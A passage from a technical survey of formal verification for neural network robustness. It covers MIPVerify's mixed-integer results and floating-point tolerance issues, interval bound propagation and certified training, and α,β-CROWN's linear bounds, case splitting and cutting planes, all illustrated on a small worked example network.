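The comparison with Reluplex used small MNIST networks and measured the time to find the nearest adversarial example with a given wrong label. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from an earlier paper rather than running the two programs side by side, but different machines can't explain a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in speed. They also compared the true distances with the lower bounds that fast incomplete verifiers had proved. In the ℓ∞ case, the best bound was less than half the true distance.

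They then ran the tool on whole test sets, with 1,200 seconds of solving time per image on eight processor cores. The radii went from 0.1 to 0.4 on MNIST and were 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Some of the networks had learned from adversarial examples, and others from a training method that keeps a provable bound on the worst-case loss low. A selection of the results:

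| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Radius | Images decided | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 99.99% | 46 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 97.0% | 136 s |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.7 s |
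| MNIST, one hidden layer | provable bound (another kind) | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 83.6% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | provable bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 99.7% | 15 s |

"Decided" means that the tool either proved the image robust or proved that it was not. For the first network, this gave an exact figure for the first time. Of the 10,000 test images, 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the radius, and the rest were robust. A standard gradient attack had found 4.11%. The attack underestimated the figure by much more on a network of the same design trained for a radius of 0.4, where it found 39.2% and the true figure was 49.0%.

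The residual network, whose shortcut connections add the output of one layer to that of a later one, was several orders of magnitude larger than anything a complete verifier had handled before. It was a poor classifier, with a test error of 73% and a verified robust accuracy of 22.4%. The 500-ReLU network was far harder to verify. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain this, since the residual network had six times as many. Another difference is that MIPVerify could rule out about seven of the ten classes for a typical CIFAR-10 image on the residual network, but none on the 500-ReLU network. On the first network in the table, the easiest by mean time, the solver needed no splitting for more than 95% of the images. Much of MIPVerify's success therefore comes from networks whose training had made their bounds tight.

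Small changes to a network can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights of the 500-ReLU network were close to zero. They set the smallest 80% in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of undecided images fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. The proofs then apply to the altered network, so the user would have to deploy it in place of the original.

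The choice of solver also affects how many images the tool can decide. For the first network in the table, it decided every image with Gurobi, but left about 0.5% undecided with Cbc and nearly 4% with GLPK, both open-source solvers.

### Why larger networks needed something else

The results above date from 2017 to 2019. In branch and bound, the solver runs on ordinary processors and has to solve a linear programme, with variables for every neuron, for each case it opens. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this is why linear programming scales badly to large networks. Verifiers that compute somewhat weaker bounds layer by layer on graphics processors can be 100 to 1,000 times faster than an off-the-shelf solver.

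A MILP solver can fail on much smaller networks if they were not trained with verification in mind. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) gave the full encoding 10,000 seconds per image on an MNIST network with 500 ReLUs, at radius 0.026. It verified 40% of the images, although attacks had left up to 90% possibly robust. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that splits cases on graphics processors, also verified 40%, in about a sixth of the time. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports that a pure MILP run in Gurobi verified no convolutional instances against attacks that may change three to six pixels by any amount.

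Current verifiers still use MILP solvers, mostly for parts of the problem. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by its own methods. NeuralSAT, which came second, calls Gurobi only for linear programmes.

Liao and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation after a short run of α,β-CROWN. Their tool gives a yes-or-no δ only to the few neurons that seem to matter most and keeps the triangle relaxation for the rest. It repeats this for each neuron in turn, layer by layer, to tighten the limits. To choose which neurons get a δ, it solves the relaxation once and scores each neuron by how far its a lies above the true ReLU value, weighted by its effect on the result. This score can overstate the benefit of making a neuron's δ an integer. In the example network at x = (1,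 0), the excess is 0.5 for both neurons, but making δ1 alone an integer leaves the minimum at −0.5. On six networks with up to 16,634 ReLUs, the method cut the share of undecided images from 20–58% to 8–15%, taking an average of 46 to 420 seconds per image.

Zhang and colleagues instead borrow the solver's *cutting planes*. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every solution with whole-number δ satisfies but some fractional ones violate. In the example network, adding the cutting plane a1 + a2 ≤ 2 raises the relaxed minimum from −0.5 to 0.5 without any splitting. They switch off Gurobi-style branching in the MILP solver so that it only generates cuts, while a graphics processor handles the cases. This method solved every instance of one benchmark, in under five seconds on average. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) points out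 that on larger networks the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tries to share computation across many queries. It passes MILP encodings produced by Marabou to SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that can reuse the search tree and cuts from an earlier run. The work is a proof of concept, similar in aim to the reuse of conflicts by Elsaleh and colleagues.

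### "Exact" up to a tolerance

The encoding is sound and complete for the real-number network. The solver, however, works in 64-bit floating point and cannot enforce every constraint exactly, so it accepts small violations. Gurobi's manual page *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists default tolerances of 10⁻⁶ for constraints and 10⁻⁵ for integer variables, so a δ of 0.00001 counts as 0.

This hardly matters in the example, where a ≤ 2·δ lets a supposedly inactive neuron output 0.00002 and the minimum margin is 0.5. But the permitted output grows with u. With a loose limit of 1,000,000, the same δ would allow an output of 10, enough to turn the margin negative. Gurobi gives nearly the same example and recommends tight limits, which improve accuracy as well as speed. Stricter tolerances reduce the effect but don't remove it.

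A leak of this kind can produce a false counterexample, which the verifier can catch by running the network on it. A wrong report of "infeasible" is worse, because it would be taken as proof that no counterexample exists. Gurobi demonstrates this kind of error on an ordinary linear programme by rescaling its variables by factors of up to 10⁸. The rescaled problem is mathematically equivalent and has the same optimum, but Gurobi's solver reports that it is "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi does not regard this as a bug, because the effect of a fixed tolerance depends on the size of the numbers it is applied to.

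Such extreme scaling is unusual, and most of a solver's decisions are right. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an academic MILP solver, using exact fractions. On general test problems that had solutions, typically fewer than ten cases per problem failed the check. But a single wrongly discarded case invalidates a proof if it contains the counterexample. Zombori and colleagues add that commercial solvers rearrange calculations by proprietary rules, so an outsider has little control over the order in which they add numbers. Researchers have since built inputs and networks for which MIPVerify issues false certificates.

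Solvers can avoid tolerances, but this makes them slower. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a mode, available since version 10.0, that solves MILPs with rational data without tolerances. To save time, it replaces much of the exact arithmetic with floating-point calculations that round in a safe direction. A verifier built on this mode could justify the claim of exactness, but only for the network defined over the real numbers.

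## Interval bound propagation: fast bounds and their limits

MIPVerify uses interval arithmetic only to prepare for its main search, but a verifier can also rely on it alone. In *interval bound propagation* (IBP), the verifier carries the input box through the network layer by layer, and if the resulting lower bound on the margin is above zero, the specification holds. IBP is sound for the real-number network and very fast, but its bounds are very loose. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, note that for networks trained in the ordinary way, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. IBP matters mainly because researchers can train a network to suit it.

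### The rules and the example network

An interval [l, u] has a centre c = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. The rules for the two kinds of step are:

```
linear layer:  new centre = W·c + b        new radius = |W|·r
ReLU:          [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]
```

Here |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value, because a weight's sign can flip an interval but doesn't affect its width. The ReLU rule works because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Each layer takes two matrix products instead of the one in an ordinary run of the network. Even if the weights are intervals too, the bounds take at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds a network's parameters throughout training.

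For the example network, the rules give:

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z1, z2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| a1, a2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| f | 0.5 | 2 | [−1.5, 2.5] |

The true range of f is [0.5, 2.5], so the computed upper bound is exact and the lower bound is too low by 2. The verifier has to return "unknown". The triangle relaxation also failed, with a lower bound of −0.5.

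The error arises because both neurons depend on the same inputs but, as the hand calculation showed, reach their maximums at different corners of the square. After the first layer, the method keeps only a range for each neuron, not the inputs that produce the ends of that range. It therefore adds two maximums that cannot occur together. This is the *dependency problem* of interval arithmetic. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a minimal example. The expression x − x is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1].

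The bounds depend on the formula used to write a function as well as on the function itself. The formulas 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) agree for every x. Both equal 1 up to x = 0, fall to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. Over [0, 2], interval propagation gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second. Baader and colleagues make the same point with two networks that compute this function.

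The overestimate usually grows with depth. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each between 0 and R, and that half its weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1. Its z then lies in [−5R, 5R] and its output in [0, 5R]. After five layers of such neurons, the interval is 3,125 times as wide as at the start.

Smaller regions are easier to verify. Over a square of radius r, intervals give the example's margin a lower bound of 2.5 − 4r, which proves robustness for every r below 0.625. The triangle relaxation works up to about 0.83, and the true limit is 1.25. A verifier can also split the region. If it divides the original square into five strips, each 0.4 wide in x2, then a1 + a2 is at most 2.4 in every strip, and intervals alone prove the specification. This doesn't work for images, because the number of boxes doubles with every pixel whose range is halved.

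### Outward rounding

The rules assume exact arithmetic, but the verifier rounds its results, and ordinary rounding could push a lower bound above the true minimum. *Outward rounding* prevents this. As Szász and colleagues describe it, when an interval's endpoint has no exact representation, the program rounds a lower endpoint towards −∞ and an upper endpoint towards +∞.

In 32-bit floating point, for instance, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2]. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1, whereas ordinary rounding gave 0. Each rounded step widens the intervals slightly, but the final bound is valid for the real-number network without the tolerances a MILP solver needs.

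The guarantee covers only the exact sum. For 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, the interval contains only 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 if 1 is added to 2²⁴ before 2²⁴ is subtracted.

### Training a network to suit the intervals

The interval bounds come from matrix products, absolute values and ReLUs, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds, which is called *certified training*. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained what was then the best certified network on CIFAR-10 this way.

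An ordinary classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which one can write in terms of the margins:

```
loss = log(1 + sum over rival classes of exp(-margin))
```

IBP training replaces each margin in the loss with its interval lower bound, which gives an upper bound on the loss at the worst input in the region. If the example network's f is the only margin, the loss is 0.08 at the centre of the square and 0.47 at the worst point, and the interval bound is 1.70. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at whatever point an attack finds, which can't exceed the true worst-case loss.

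*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines IBP so that it bounds the difference between two scores directly. This helps because the program can merge the subtraction into the last layer's weights, so any contribution that both scores share cancels before it can widen the interval.

Training can tighten the interval bound by changing the weights, as a small change to the example network shows. If x2 has a weight w between 0 and 1, then z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2. The true minimum margin is 0.5 for every such w, while the interval bound is 0.5 − 2w. Reducing w from 1 to 0.2 raises the bound from −1.5 to 0.1, which is enough to prove the specification. But the new network makes less use of x2, so ordinary accuracy may suffer if x2 carries information about the class.

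With untrained weights and the full radius, the intervals can be so wide that the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink all the weights, whatever the data. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the radius gradually during training. *BernBRS* (2026) uses an adaptive rule for its networks, which have polynomials in place of ReLUs. The radius starts at a tenth of its target. After each pass through the data, the program multiplies it by 1.25 if at least 80% of 2,000 test images are certified, and by 0.8 otherwise. Reaching the target takes at least 11 of the 40 passes. (Using test images to steer training makes the final test result look somewhat better than it should.)

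Baader and colleagues report that Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255. The network's ordinary accuracy was 49.49%, while the best networks without certificates at the time exceeded 95%.

### Results in 2026

Most of the later methods combine the interval loss with a loss from an attack. The simplest, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two. SABR computes intervals over a smaller box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS does the same with SABR's smaller box.

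*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which adds a *teacher*, a network of the same design that has already been trained on adversarial examples. The new network receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the original image. The loss also includes the usual interval term. CC-DIST, an earlier method with a teacher, copies the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities.

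These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst case. This does no harm, because the certificates come from a verifier that runs after training. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, whose linear bounds are tighter than intervals. They compare the following results on CIFAR-10, where the first figure is the verified robust accuracy (the literature often says "certified accuracy") and the second is the ordinary accuracy:

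| Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 55.99% / 67.49% | 35.28% / 48.51% |
| SABR | 63.61% / 77.86% | 35.34% / 52.71% |
| TAPS or STAPS, whichever was better | 64.21% / 77.05% | 35.25% / 49.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% / 78.82% | 35.41% / 54.28% |
| CC-DIST | 64.60% / 81.55% | 35.52% / 55.13% |
| AD-CERT | 65.08% / 79.21% | 35.84% / 53.69% |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 56.94% / 67.72% | 40.39% / 54.84% |

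The best method certifies nine percentage points more than IBP alone at the smaller radius, but only about half a point more at the larger one, where even the 2018 result was less than four points lower. The differences between the leading methods are close to the variation between runs. In a second experiment by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT reached 65.20% and 35.60%, so its lead over the published CC-DIST result at 8/255 was 0.32 or 0.08 points, depending on the experiment.

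SortNet is the exception at 8/255. Its architecture guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. Its lead suggests that the plateau near 35% comes from ReLU networks and their training methods rather than from the images.

The new networks have much lower ordinary accuracy. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, put the accuracy of the best non-robust networks on CIFAR-10 above 99%. AD-CERT's teachers are a fairer comparison because they have the same seven-layer design. The teachers reach 88.67% at the smaller radius and 73.55% at the larger one, which is 9.5 and 19.9 points more than the new networks. However, the new networks can be verified, whereas α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images for any of the teachers within 1,000 seconds.

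A better verifier could raise AD-CERT's verified robust accuracy at 8/255 by at most 0.85 points, because only 36.69% of the test images are still classified correctly under a strong set of attacks. Any larger improvement would require a different network.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Melis and colleagues report that training with tighter linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, although tighter bounds might be expected to produce better networks. They cite *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović and colleagues, which attributes this to the tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

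A linear method bounds each ReLU's output a from below by a linear function of its input z. A common rule uses a ≥ 0 if the interval for z extends further below zero than above, and a ≥ z otherwise. For z in [−2, 1.99], this gives a lower bound of 0 on a, but for z in [−2, 2.01], it gives −2. A tiny change in one weight can therefore move the bound by 2, and the gradient does not show that such a jump is near. The interval rule gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

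The looseness can also help, because it penalises the weights that make a network hard to analyse. In the version of the example with weight w, the triangle relaxation bounds the margin by 0.5 − w, while intervals give 0.5 − 2w. As w grows, the interval bound falls twice as fast, so training on it favours small w more strongly. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues showing that interval training produces networks on which intervals are tighter, while training with other relaxations does not.

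Too much of this pressure lowers accuracy, so the mixed losses give the interval term a small weight. Melis and colleagues varied that weight between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images. As they reduced it, ordinary accuracy rose, while verified robust accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Which networks intervals can analyse

The gap between ordinary and verified accuracy raises the question of whether accurate networks with tight interval bounds exist. Baader and colleagues proved that they do. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose lower and upper interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over that box.

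The construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and uses a small network for each slice. The interval computed for each small network is never wider than the height of its slice. For any input box, at most two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum are imprecise, so neither end of the output interval is off by more than δ. Each small network is a sum of "bumps", functions that equal 1 on one box of a fine grid and drop to 0 just outside it.

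So for any network that is accurate and robust with some margin, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be certified with intervals. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find one, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

Finding such a network may still be infeasible. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem from ReLU to most activation functions in use, but its construction, like the original, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of 784 pixels into ten intervals gives a grid of 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

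They also showed that there is unlikely to be an efficient way to estimate a network's output range accurately. Suppose a network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to estimate its lowest and highest outputs to within δ. If δ is 1/2 or more, answering 1/2 for both is always good enough. For any smaller δ, the task is harder than the NP-complete problems, assuming that co-NP is not contained in NP. The difficulty jumps at 1/2 because a network can encode a logical formula so that its highest output is close to 1 if the formula has a solution and close to 0 if not. An estimate with an error well below 1/2 therefore shows whether the formula has a solution.

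A fast method for converting any network into one that interval arithmetic can analyse precisely would solve this task, because running interval arithmetic once on the converted network would give the estimate. Under the same assumption, no such method exists, even when the original network is already robust.

Mirman and colleagues proved another kind of limit, using three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be negative at the outer two points and positive at the middle one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so each can have any robustness radius below 1. No single ReLU network, whatever its size, lets intervals prove the correct sign around all three points for *every* such radius.

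The proof uses continuity. The output of such a network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the interval bounds for some interval strictly between them contain that value. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that contain 0, so for some radius below 1, interval bounds cannot prove that the output is positive.

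This seems to contradict the theorem of Baader and colleagues, but the two statements differ in what they fix first. Take the networks

```
f(x) = 1 - (ReLU(x - t) + ReLU(-x - t)) / (1 - t)      0 ≤ t < 1
```

For every t, f is positive exactly when x lies between −1 and 1, so the network is robust at all three points for every radius below 1. Intervals can prove this for the outer points. For the middle point they succeed only at radii below (1 + t)/2, which is 0.5 for t = 0 and 0.95 for t = 0.9. For any given radius below 1, the proof succeeds if t is large enough, but no single t works for all such radii, and the weights grow without limit as t approaches 1. Likewise, Baader and colleagues fix the tolerance δ before they choose the network. Close enough to the class boundary, the margin is smaller than δ, and their theorem gives no guarantee there.

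Mirman and colleagues think their result explains the poor accuracy of provable networks. The theorem doesn't show this, because it concerns proofs at every radius up to the class boundary, while the benchmarks only require proofs at one fixed radius, such as 8/255.

Mirman and colleagues have a second result that holds at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, no such network can be proved robust with intervals once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points at α = 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still be robust on such points, so the obstacle is the proof method. Citing Wang and colleagues, they note that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation theorem.

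### The same question in floating point

All these theorems concern real-number networks, and their proofs don't simply carry over to computer arithmetic, which rounds. For example, Baader and colleagues use a small network that picks the smaller of two numbers. Hwang and colleagues point out that rounding makes this network give a wrong answer when its inputs are 1 and a number as small as the rounding error.

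Hwang and colleagues used a new construction to prove a stronger theorem for floating-point networks. For any function, continuous or not, whose values are rounded to the number format, there is a floating-point network whose interval result on every box of inputs between −1 and 1 is exactly the range of the rounded function, with no tolerance δ. It follows that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with intervals at the same radius.

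This is possible because a number format is finite. Mirman and colleagues' limit depends on a continuous function passing through 0 between two classes, and on radii that can be arbitrarily close to 1. A floating-point network can jump from a positive value at one number to a negative value at the next, and there is a largest radius below 1. Rounding even makes ReLUs unnecessary. Networks made only of additions and multiplications by constants are linear in exact arithmetic, but Hwang and colleagues use their rounding errors to represent any function.

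The theorem does not give a practical way to train a network, because its construction uses a separate component for every box on which the function is large enough. The 32-bit format has about two billion numbers between −1 and 1, so the number of possible 784-pixel images has more than 7,000 digits.

Hwang and colleagues also compute intervals differently, rounding both ends to the nearest floating-point number, as the network does, instead of outward. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, this gives the single point 0, which is what the machine computes, although the exact answer is 1. Their intervals are therefore sound for the deployed network, provided the machine adds each neuron's inputs in the same fixed order as the analysis.

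## α,β-CROWN: linear bounds refined by splitting cases

Interval arithmetic loses the connection between neurons that depend on the same inputs. MIPVerify keeps this connection but has to solve a linear programme for every case. α,β-CROWN keeps some of it by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, which takes far less computation than solving a linear programme. If the resulting bound on the margin is too weak, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and bounds many of them at once on a graphics processor.

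### Linear bounds on a ReLU

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called their version of these bounds CROWN. Singh and colleagues called theirs DeepPoly. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, both enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

```
upper line:   a ≤ u·(z - l)/(u - l)
lower line:   a ≥ α·z                  0 ≤ α ≤ 1
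```

The upper line runs through the points (l, 0) and (u, u) and forms the top of MIPVerify's triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required both lines to have the same slope. Allowing different slopes raised the radius that Zhang, Weng and colleagues could certify by up to 26%.

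The verifier then works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output a with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line if a has a positive coefficient and the upper line if it has a negative one.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the coefficients.
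4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

This gives a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ box of radius ε around a point x₀ is w·x₀ + c − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in w, so computing it needs no solver.

In the example network, both neurons have limits of −2 and 2, and the upper line is a ≤ 0.5·z + 1:

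```
f = 2.5 - a1 - a2
  ≥ 2.5 - (0.5·z1 + 1) - (0.5·z2 + 1)
  = 0.5 - 0.5·(x1 + x2) - 0.5·(x1 - x2)
  = 0.5 - x1
```

The minimum over the square is −0.5, which improves on the −1.5 from intervals because x2 cancels in the last step. But a lower bound of −0.5 still doesn't prove the property.

Both lines depend on l and u. In a deep network, the verifier finds these limits by running the same substitution for every neuron, layer by layer, which takes most of the computation. Even so, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the lines.

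### The convex relaxation barrier

With l and u fixed, better lines cannot close the gap between −0.5 and the true minimum of 0.5. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit for all methods that take one neuron at a time and replace the exact relation between z and a with a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is the triangle, so no such method can beat the linear programme that uses a triangle for every neuron with the same l and u. In the example network, that programme has a minimum of −0.5, which the substitution above already reaches.

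Some verifiers work on the *dual* problem instead, adjusting a set of multipliers to raise a lower bound on the margin rather than searching for values that minimise it. Salman and colleagues showed that the dual has the same optimum as the original triangle-based problem, even when the dual is built from the exact ReLUs.

Salman and colleagues measured how far this limit lies from the true robustness of networks and from the fast methods of the time. They solved the triangle relaxation exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some trained normally and some for robustness, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The radii it certified were only slightly larger than those from a fast dual method by Wong and Kolter, while the radii at which an attack found adversarial examples were 1.5 to 5 times larger. Part of that gap may come from the weakness of the attack, since the true radius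 lies somewhere in between. However, the optimal relaxation was also not much closer than the fast methods to a MILP solver's exact answers for the share of images open to attack. Most of the looseness therefore comes from the triangles themselves, and a faster or cleverer way of optimising over them would gain little.

### Constraints that pass the barrier

The cutting plane a1 + a2 ≤ 2 raised MIPVerify's relaxed minimum from −0.5 to 0.5. It passes the barrier because it constrains two neurons together, while each triangle constrains only one.

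A *multi-neuron relaxation* consists of constraints of this kind. Finding them takes a lot of computation. The hand calculation checked four combinations of signs to establish a1 + a2 ≤ 2, and a group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, say that existing methods compute joint constraints for every neuron, solve MILPs or rely on earlier splits. Their method computes joint constraints for only a few neurons and uses ordinary lines for the rest. It chooses the few with the rules verifiers use to decide where to split, because those rules are already designed to identify neurons whose single-neuron bounds are too loose. They built the method into Marabou and tested it on robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks. It solved 49% more queries than Marabou alone, with 17% less running time.

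The barrier limits relaxations that, like the triangle, describe each neuron through z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it without joint constraints, using a tighter relaxation that still treats each neuron by itself but can relate a directly to the layer's inputs. In the example network, a1 ≤ 1 + x2 holds everywhere in the square, because 1 + x2 is never negative and x1 is at most 1. For the same reasons, a2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two again gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2, so two single-neuron constraints are enough for the proof.

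### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

α,β-CROWN mainly gets past the barrier by branch and bound, as MIPVerify's solver does, splitting unstable neurons into the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. The example network again requires two splits:

| Case | a1 replaced by | a2 replaced by | Lower bound on f | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5·z1 + 1 | 0.5·z2 + 1 | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
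| z1 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.5·z2 + 1 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | z1 | 0.5·z2 + 1 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | z1 | 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | z1 | z2 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The case z1 ≤ 0 is settled without further splitting, while z1 ≥ 0 needs a split on z2. MIPVerify's solver worked through the same five problems and reached the same result, but here each bound takes only a few multiplications.

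α,β-CROWN first attacks the network in search of a counterexample, then tries to prove the specification with linear bounds alone, and starts splitting only if both fail. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of the tool, 19 of 59 solved queries needed splitting on a residual network for CIFAR-10, compared with 116 of 129 on a network for TinyImageNet.

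### What α and β do

α and β are numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten its bounds. The slope of the lower line, α, has no effect on the example's margin because a1 and a2 both have negative coefficients, so only the upper lines enter the bound. Suppose instead that a margin contains ReLU(x) − 0.5·x, with x between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 0. The lower line gives a lower bound of (α − 0.5)·x, whose minimum is −|α − 0.5|. The usual fixed choices, α = 0 and α = 1, both give −0.5, while α = 0.5 gives the exact answer.

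Each unstable neuron has its own slope α, and the best values depend on one another. α-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent, keeping the network's weights fixed. It computes how the final bound changes with each α, adjusts all the slopes slightly to raise the bound, and repeats. Every set of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the resulting bounds as competitive with those from linear programming.

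A split makes one neuron linear, but it also restricts the inputs. Plain bound propagation ignores this restriction because it always optimises over the whole box. The multiplier β accounts for it. Ignoring the restriction did not loosen the bounds in the table above, because each minimum occurs at an input that satisfies the split.

Suppose instead that the verifier wants the maximum of x1 + x2 over the square, in a case where x1 ≤ 0. Over the whole square the maximum is 2, at (1, 1), which the split excludes. For any β ≥ 0, the term −β·x1 is zero or positive at every permitted input, so adding it can only raise the value there:

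```
x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 - β·x1 = (1 - β)·x1 + x2
```

The right-hand side is at most |1 − β| + 1 over the whole square. This bound is 2 at β = 0, as before, and falls to 1 at β = 1, the true maximum under the split. Raising β above 1 loosens the bound but keeps it valid. β-CROWN adds such a term for every split and adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes.

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, and the best multipliers give the network's exact minimum in that case. The method is therefore complete for the real-number network, as long as the optimiser finds those multipliers.

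### Graphics processors and the number of cases

Bound propagation consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. The cases are also independent and share the same weights, so the verifier can bound thousands of them in one batch. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) avoids calling a linear programming solver inside α,β-CROWN because such solvers usually run on CPUs and would delay the batch.

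If a proof needs every path to go d splits deep, there are 2ᵈ cases to close, so a verifier that runs 1,000 times faster can go only about ten levels deeper in the same time. How deep the splits must go varies greatly from one image to the next. On one CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues found that a standard branching rule needed a median of 52 branches per query but a mean of 63,474, and 5% of the queries ran out of time.

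Most later research on α,β-CROWN has therefore focused on reducing the number of cases by excluding some in advance, tightening the bounds inside each one, or choosing better splits.

### Cutting planes

Bound propagation can also use a cutting plane such as a1 + a2 ≤ 2, with one more multiplier, γ ≥ 0. Since a1 + a2 − 2 is never positive,

```
f ≥ f + γ·(a1 + a2 - 2) = 2.5 - 2γ - (1 - γ)·(a1 + a2)
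```

With γ = 1, the neurons disappear from the expression and leave a lower bound of 0.5.

BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, does without the MILP solver that supplies the cuts in GCP-CROWN, the method by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. It learns cuts from cases that α,β-CROWN has already closed. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, give the general form. As in MIPVerify, let δ be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If the verifier has closed the case where neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive, the cut is

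```
δ1 + δ2 - δ3 ≤ 1
```

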